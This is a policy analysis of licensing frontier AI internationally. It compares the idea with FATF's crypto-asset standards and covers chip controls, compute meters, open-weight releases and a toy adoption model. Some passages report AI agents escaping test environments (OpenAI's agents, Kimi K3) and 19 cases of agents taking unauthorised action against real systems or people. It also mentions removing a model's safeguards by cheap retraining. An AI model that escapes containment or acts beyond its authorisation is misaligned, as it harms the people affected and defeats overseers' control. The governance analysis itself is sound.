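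The United States has begun to pressure countries through which chips leak to China. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient's parent company is American. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. That would penalise countries for staying outside a system of rules, though these rules concern keeping chips from China rather than testing models.

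### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors who found dummy servers would have benefited from chips whose location and workload could be verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 such mechanisms, the simplest of which rely on existing records, such as cloud companies' billing data. Software that analyses power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator trying to disguise its work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot show whether it is training a chatbot or simulating the climate.

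A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to each chip to deduct every computation from an authorised allowance. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nvidia's chips already count operations for debugging, but a determined owner could probably tamper with the counters through the chip's firmware.

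Nobody has built a working prototype of a secure meter. The taxonomy cites estimates that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough data centres another four. Even if the work began now, the meters would not be common until between 2032 and the end of 2034, and Corvane could keep using older chips. The taxonomy also finds that, in general, the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

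### A model anyone can download

A year after its online release, Corvane publishes the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, which a fast home connection of one gigabit a second can download in a little over an hour. Corvane could delete the original the next day, but the copies would keep working. Each copy runs without contacting Corvane, so the company has no account to close and cannot force an update. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars.

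Most of the tools that could restrict the online model do little once the model can be downloaded. The Union can still fine Corvane, if it can collect, and the prospect of a fine may influence the next release. It can also ask hosting sites to take the files down, which makes them harder to find but does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Blocking Corvane's website or app achieves even less, because other companies can offer the same model. When Italy acted against DeepSeek's app, Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's published R1 model from their own data centres. A chip embargo might delay Corvane's next model but would not affect one that already exists.

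States can still regulate the businesses that run the model for others. A model of this size needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so most people will use it through a cloud company. Host states could forbid cloud companies and large employers to run an unlicensed frontier model, much as China forbids public chatbots to use unfiled models. That would keep Corvane's model out of most legal commerce. It would not stop a criminal group with a few servers, which may be the kind of user the licence was meant to guard against.

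### What the lag is worth

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a licence that covers only the leading closed developers can still delay a dangerous ability. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the lag was about a year. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimates use different measures, so the gap did not necessarily shrink by three-quarters, and the newer one is more than a year old. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. For hacking, though, the lag may be short. In British tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around the barriers of its test environment only a month after OpenAI disclosed its own agents' escape.

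Suppose a licensing authority tests a closed model in January and finds that it can discover serious flaws in common software. The authority requires the developer to add safeguards and give software companies early access so that they can repair the flaws. If Corvane ignores licensing and is three months behind this developer, the companies have until April, when Corvane publishes a model with the same ability. If Corvane is a year behind, they have until the following January.

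The months that licensing gains are useful only if people use them well. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, and banks and hospitals can install the fixes. Licensing may also slow Corvane itself, because developers often train models on the answers of better ones (distillation). If the leading model is released later or with restrictions, its imitators have less to learn from. It also helps that a few governments can cover most frontier developers.

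The licensed developer, however, pays for a delay that Corvane avoids. For a company of Corvane's size, a three-week delay costs 231 million euros per release, and some of the customers who leave during it will not return. If they move to Corvane, more people will use a model that no authority has tested. The licensed developer also has to pay for security and outside testing, while the businesses most willing to evade the rules may buy smuggled chips or rent chips through an intermediary. A licence enforced in this way could reduce the share of AI use that anyone supervises, even if every licensed model became safer.

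The first argument is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because three months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. The second argument becomes stronger as customers find it easier to switch, and governments can partly answer it by making large businesses responsible for the models they run. Both arguments assume that Corvane is behind. If a developer in a country without a licence reached a dangerous ability first and published the weights, the other countries would have no lag in which to prepare.

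## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The two crypto-asset standards and the seven AI regimes differ most in what happens to those that don't comply. These are countries in the first two rows of the table and developers in the others.

| Case | Is it law? | Is it applied? | What a non-complier loses | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF's licensing standard for crypto-asset firms | Where a country enacts it; 95 report that they have | Partly; 67 countries report acting against a firm | Foreign payments, if FATF grey-lists the country, but rarely over crypto-assets alone | Offshore firms, by evasion |
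| Basel Committee's capital rule for banks' crypto-assets | Where a member enacts it | Unevenly, and the Committee is reviewing it | Some reputation | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly; formal requests, no known fine | Up to 3% of turnover, possibly the European market | Meta refused the code; over 40 European companies asked for a pause |
| China's filing | Yes | Yes, for public services | Access to the Chinese public | None known |
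| US review | No | Yes, for at least one model | Nothing by law, but export controls are a threat | OpenAI, as a long-term practice |
| South Korea's frontier rule | Yes | Not yet; no model covered when it took effect | At most 30 million won (20,300 dollars) | American industry association CCIA, think tank ITIF |
| India's permission rule of 2024 | A ministry's advisory | Withdrawn after two weeks | No known penalty | Start-up founders |
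| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, without penalties | As advice | No fine | Companies opposed a stricter law |
| The UK's promised frontier bill | No | No | Nothing | Ministers reportedly delayed it to stay in line with Washington |

A rule's legal status is a poor guide to whether it works. South Korea has a statute for frontier models but has not applied it to anyone. The American review delayed GPT-5.6 by about 12 days even though no statute requires it. China and the United States are the only governments known to have held up a release, and neither relied on a fine, since each could immediately cut a developer off from customers.

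### Five explanations of uneven adoption

Fear of losing access to foreign money explains Vanuatu's case well, since its parliament changed the law quickly after foreign banks closed accounts there. But the European Union passed the AI Act when no outside body was threatening it, and China introduced its filing requirement for domestic reasons. Outside pressure can make a reluctant government pass a law, but the most demanding AI rules so far have come from governments that wanted them.

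Competition for industry works as an explanation for Japan, whose ministers avoided penalties because they wanted to attract AI companies. It doesn't fit China, which is trying to overtake American developers but still makes its own developers wait for officials. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the European Union, none of which it counts as home to a frontier developer. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, as one would expect of countries with little AI industry to lose, but neither has passed its bill. Apart from the European Union, only South Korea has enacted binding duties on developers by its own choice, and it is spending billions of dollars on a national model. Wanting an AI industry did not stop South Korea from passing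 the law, though it may help explain why the fines are tiny.

The crypto ratings provide the best evidence on administrative capacity. FATF finds that countries with less capacity struggle most, and it rates nine parts of the standard separately. Of 149 countries, 87 have met or mostly met the part on cooperating with foreign authorities, which many can do under laws they already had. Only 62 have done so for identifying who is running a crypto business, and 43 for the duties that firms must follow, including the travel rule. In the survey, 124 of 145 governments said they had assessed the risks of crypto-assets, but outside assessors found that only 48 of 149 had largely met the requirement to assess those risks and act on the results.

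The United Kingdom has some of the best AI testers in the world but no frontier AI law. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap between testing and enforcement elsewhere. Of the 31 public bodies in their sample that were created specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers, and one of those four would be created by a Kenyan bill that has not passed. None of the institutes that evaluate models has such powers. Hiring more testers would therefore not be enough in most of these countries, because someone also needs the power to act on a bad result.

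India's permission rule failed partly because companies could not tell which models counted as "untested". The Basel rule was clear enough for a bank to calculate exactly how much capital it needed for bitcoin, but the United States and the United Kingdom still declined to apply it as written. Legislatures don't seem to wait for good definitions before they regulate. Schwab and colleagues found 20 binding instruments that affect general-purpose AI, and 15 of them do not define it or any similar class of model.

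Poor definitions cause more trouble when countries try to use one another's rules. The European Union presumes that a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the same model is below South Korea's threshold. The Korean rule depends on two further conditions. Korean and European officials therefore could not simply accept each other's lists of covered models.

The stance of the strongest states best explains the Basel case, where the Committee reopened a finished standard after two countries with major banking centres held out. However, the European Commission's powers over frontier models began on schedule even though its most likely targets were American. A strong neighbour can also make adoption seem unnecessary. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. If the expert is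 right, a wider European effect would lead to fewer national laws, and counting statutes would miss it.

Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations, which often occur together, as they did in India. Still, they seem to apply at different stages. Outside pressure and the position of the strongest states mainly affect whether a government adopts a rule. Capacity and definitions matter more once officials have to apply it. The wish for an industry can weaken a rule at either stage.

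### What the country comparisons measure

Schwab and colleagues read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and they recorded when a full search found nothing. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, and 85 of those provisions (22%) are binding. The European Union has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, but Brazil's concern courts, elections and crimes rather than model developers. The United Kingdom's 12 are all in laws on online safety and crime.

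Ten of the 20 jurisdictions are reported to have no binding provision. That total somewhat overstates the gap, because it includes France and Germany, where the AI Act applies directly. It also seems to leave out two binding provisions in a Dubai financial free zone, the only ones in the United Arab Emirates.

The bigger limit is that the study covers what documents require, not what anyone does. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that public purchasing reinforces this. Japan has no binding provision in the data, so its score probably understates how far companies comply. The sample is not random, and the categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps make the European Union's regime appear the most complete. The study also excludes defence.

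Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh include the United States and China among their 24 countries and give more weight to action. Their *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* asks 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped under 22 indicators. The answers place each country in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S at the top to D. The tier depends on meeting particular combinations of conditions, so a country cannot reach the top by adopting many minor policies. The report treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

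The indicator closest to licensing concerns control over deployment. A country can reach tier A if it requires approval, a licence or a filing, if it has a procedure for suspending or withdrawing a system, and if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since January 2024. Only five of the 24 countries are in the top two tiers on this indicator, compared with 16 for setting and updating standards.

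A country whose rules exist only on paper would find it harder to score well on these ratings than on a count of statutes, but a high rating does not show that a country can assess a frontier model. The method counts decisions by data-protection authorities about particular AI products. Italy's order against DeepSeek could therefore count as an intervention, although it concerned personal data and involved no test of whether the model was dangerous. Company documents also count towards some indicators, which favours countries with large developers.

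The researchers recorded "No" when they found no public evidence of an arrangement, so a government that keeps its procedures secret can score badly. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same European regulations. The high-income countries did best overall, while the upper-middle-income group and the poorest group were about level. The poorest group consists of only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so this is weak evidence about poor countries. The report sensibly publishes no overall scores or rankings.

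The two studies agree that governments have created institutions faster than powers. But neither sent examiners to question officials, as FATF does.

### An illustrative model of adoption

A simple model shows why the position of large markets matters so much. All its numbers are invented. Joining a common licensing regime costs a country 4, for staff, tests and delays, and gives it 1 in safety at home. Its developers also lose business to competitors that need no licence. That loss is 3 times the share of the world market outside the regime. Members shut non-members out of their markets, so joining also avoids a loss of 8 times the share inside, $s$. The net gain from joining is

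$$1 - 4 - 3(1-s) + 8s = 11s - 6.$$

With exclusion, a country gains by joining once $s$ exceeds $6/11$, or about 55%. Without exclusion, the net gain is $3s - 6$, which is negative even when every other country has joined.

| Share of the market inside the regime | Net gain with exclusion | Net gain without exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| 35% | −2.15 | −4.95 |
| 55% | 0.05 | −4.35 |
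| 80% | 2.8 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 5.0 | −3.0 |

Suppose the United States has 45% of the market, China 20%, the European Union 15% and all other countries 20%. If everyone except the United States and China joins, the regime covers 35% of the market and its members would do better to leave. If China also joins, it covers 55%, and membership is barely worthwhile. If the United States joins instead of China, it covers 80%, and countries outside have a strong reason to join. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start first and expand. In this model, that works only if the founders have some other reason to stay until the regime has passed 55%.

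The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If governments think there is only a 50% chance that members will exclude them, the avoided loss falls to $4s$ and the threshold rises to 86%, so the United States without China is no longer enough. If shared testing halves the cost of joining to 2, the threshold falls to 36%.

The conclusion that joining is never worthwhile without exclusion also depends on the low value assigned to safety at home. A government that valued its own rule at more than 7 would adopt it even without partners. China's filing looks like such a case, because the government wanted control over online speech anyway.

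The model leaves out the main argument for international licensing, which is that one country's rules protect people in others. If every country joins, each loses 4 and gains 1 in safety at home, so each is 3 worse off than without the regime. The regime is worthwhile only if the protection each country gets from the others' licensing is worth more than 3. Exclusion could keep countries in the regime equally well whether its standard is useful or useless.

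It also leaves out cheating. Suppose a country can pass the law without applying it, at a cost of 1, with no gain in safety and no burden on its developers. When the regime covers 80% of the market, complying only on paper is worth $8 \times 0.8 - 1 = 5.4$, compared with 2.8 for real adoption. If members exclude every cheat they catch, they must catch more than about 41% of cheats to make real adoption worth more. FATF's long evaluations are expensive, but a regime that relied on governments' own reports would encourage cheating.

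Real countries also differ in size and in what they would lose. The United States keeps its home market whatever other countries do, so exclusion would hurt it less than it would hurt Singapore. Shutting out a large supplier would also hurt the members, which makes the threat less credible.

### How far the crypto comparison holds

The two fields are most alike when the supplier is abroad, because authorities in both end up pressuring app stores, banks or cloud companies instead of the supplier.

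Definitions also keep changing in both fields. FATF had to clarify in 2021 which assets and firms its crypto rules covered, and in 2026 it published further reports on stablecoins, private wallets, offshore firms and decentralised finance. South Korea's ministry suggested replacing its compute threshold two months after the law took effect. An AI standard would probably need a permanent staff to revise it, and countries would enforce different versions in the meantime.

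Regulators in both fields also struggle with software that nobody controls. In FATF's survey, 44 of 142 governments said their measures against crypto risks cover decentralised finance, but hardly any license it. Writing a rule that covers the software is easier than finding someone to license, and regulators face the same difficulty with an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

Frontier AI has few developers, which makes supervision easier than it is for crypto-assets but the politics harder. FATF's standard can work without a small country that has three exchanges, but an AI standard without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

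Frontier developers also depend on scarce chips, whereas an exchange can run on ordinary servers. This gives governments a point of control that FATF lacks, although it limits the building of models better than their use. Trager and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes little computing power compared with training one.

AI has no equivalent of correspondent banking. A bank in a listed country needs foreign banks to accept its payments every day, so the penalty starts quickly and continues until the country reforms. Chips keep working for years after the supplier refuses to sell more. Online access to American models is closer to a payment system because it can be cut off quickly. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening in June 2026. But one government controls that penalty, which falls on users rather than on a foreign developer that ignores the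 rules.

Financial supervisors might provide a partial substitute. Schwab and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued formally non-binding AI guidance in 2026, which banks treat as binding because they could lose their banking licences for ignoring it. Supervisors could use the same influence to keep banks from running an unlicensed frontier model, but they would have none over a software company or a criminal group.

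Frontier AI's military value is another reason to expect licensing to meet more resistance than FATF did. A frontier model may be useful for intelligence or cyberattacks, while an unlicensed crypto exchange is of little use to most armies. The AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and South Korea's law has a similar exemption, whose scope the president sets by decree. Trager and colleagues would exempt only AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. A model that a company develops for the public and later sells to an army would still be civilian and need a licence. The government that bought it would have a reason to protect the developer from foreign inspectors, or from a delay that helped a rival.

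The greatest difference may be how much harm a single failure could do. FATF's standard is useful even when many countries apply it badly, because each exchange that checks its customers makes money laundering a little harder. Partial coverage is worth less if one AI model could cause a disaster. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Nobody has shown that a current model could cause harm on the scale that licensing's supporters fear. But while FATF can reasonably concentrate on the places that account for about 97% of the crypto market, an AI regulator could not ignore a similarly small share of developers if one of them was about to publish a dangerous model's weights.
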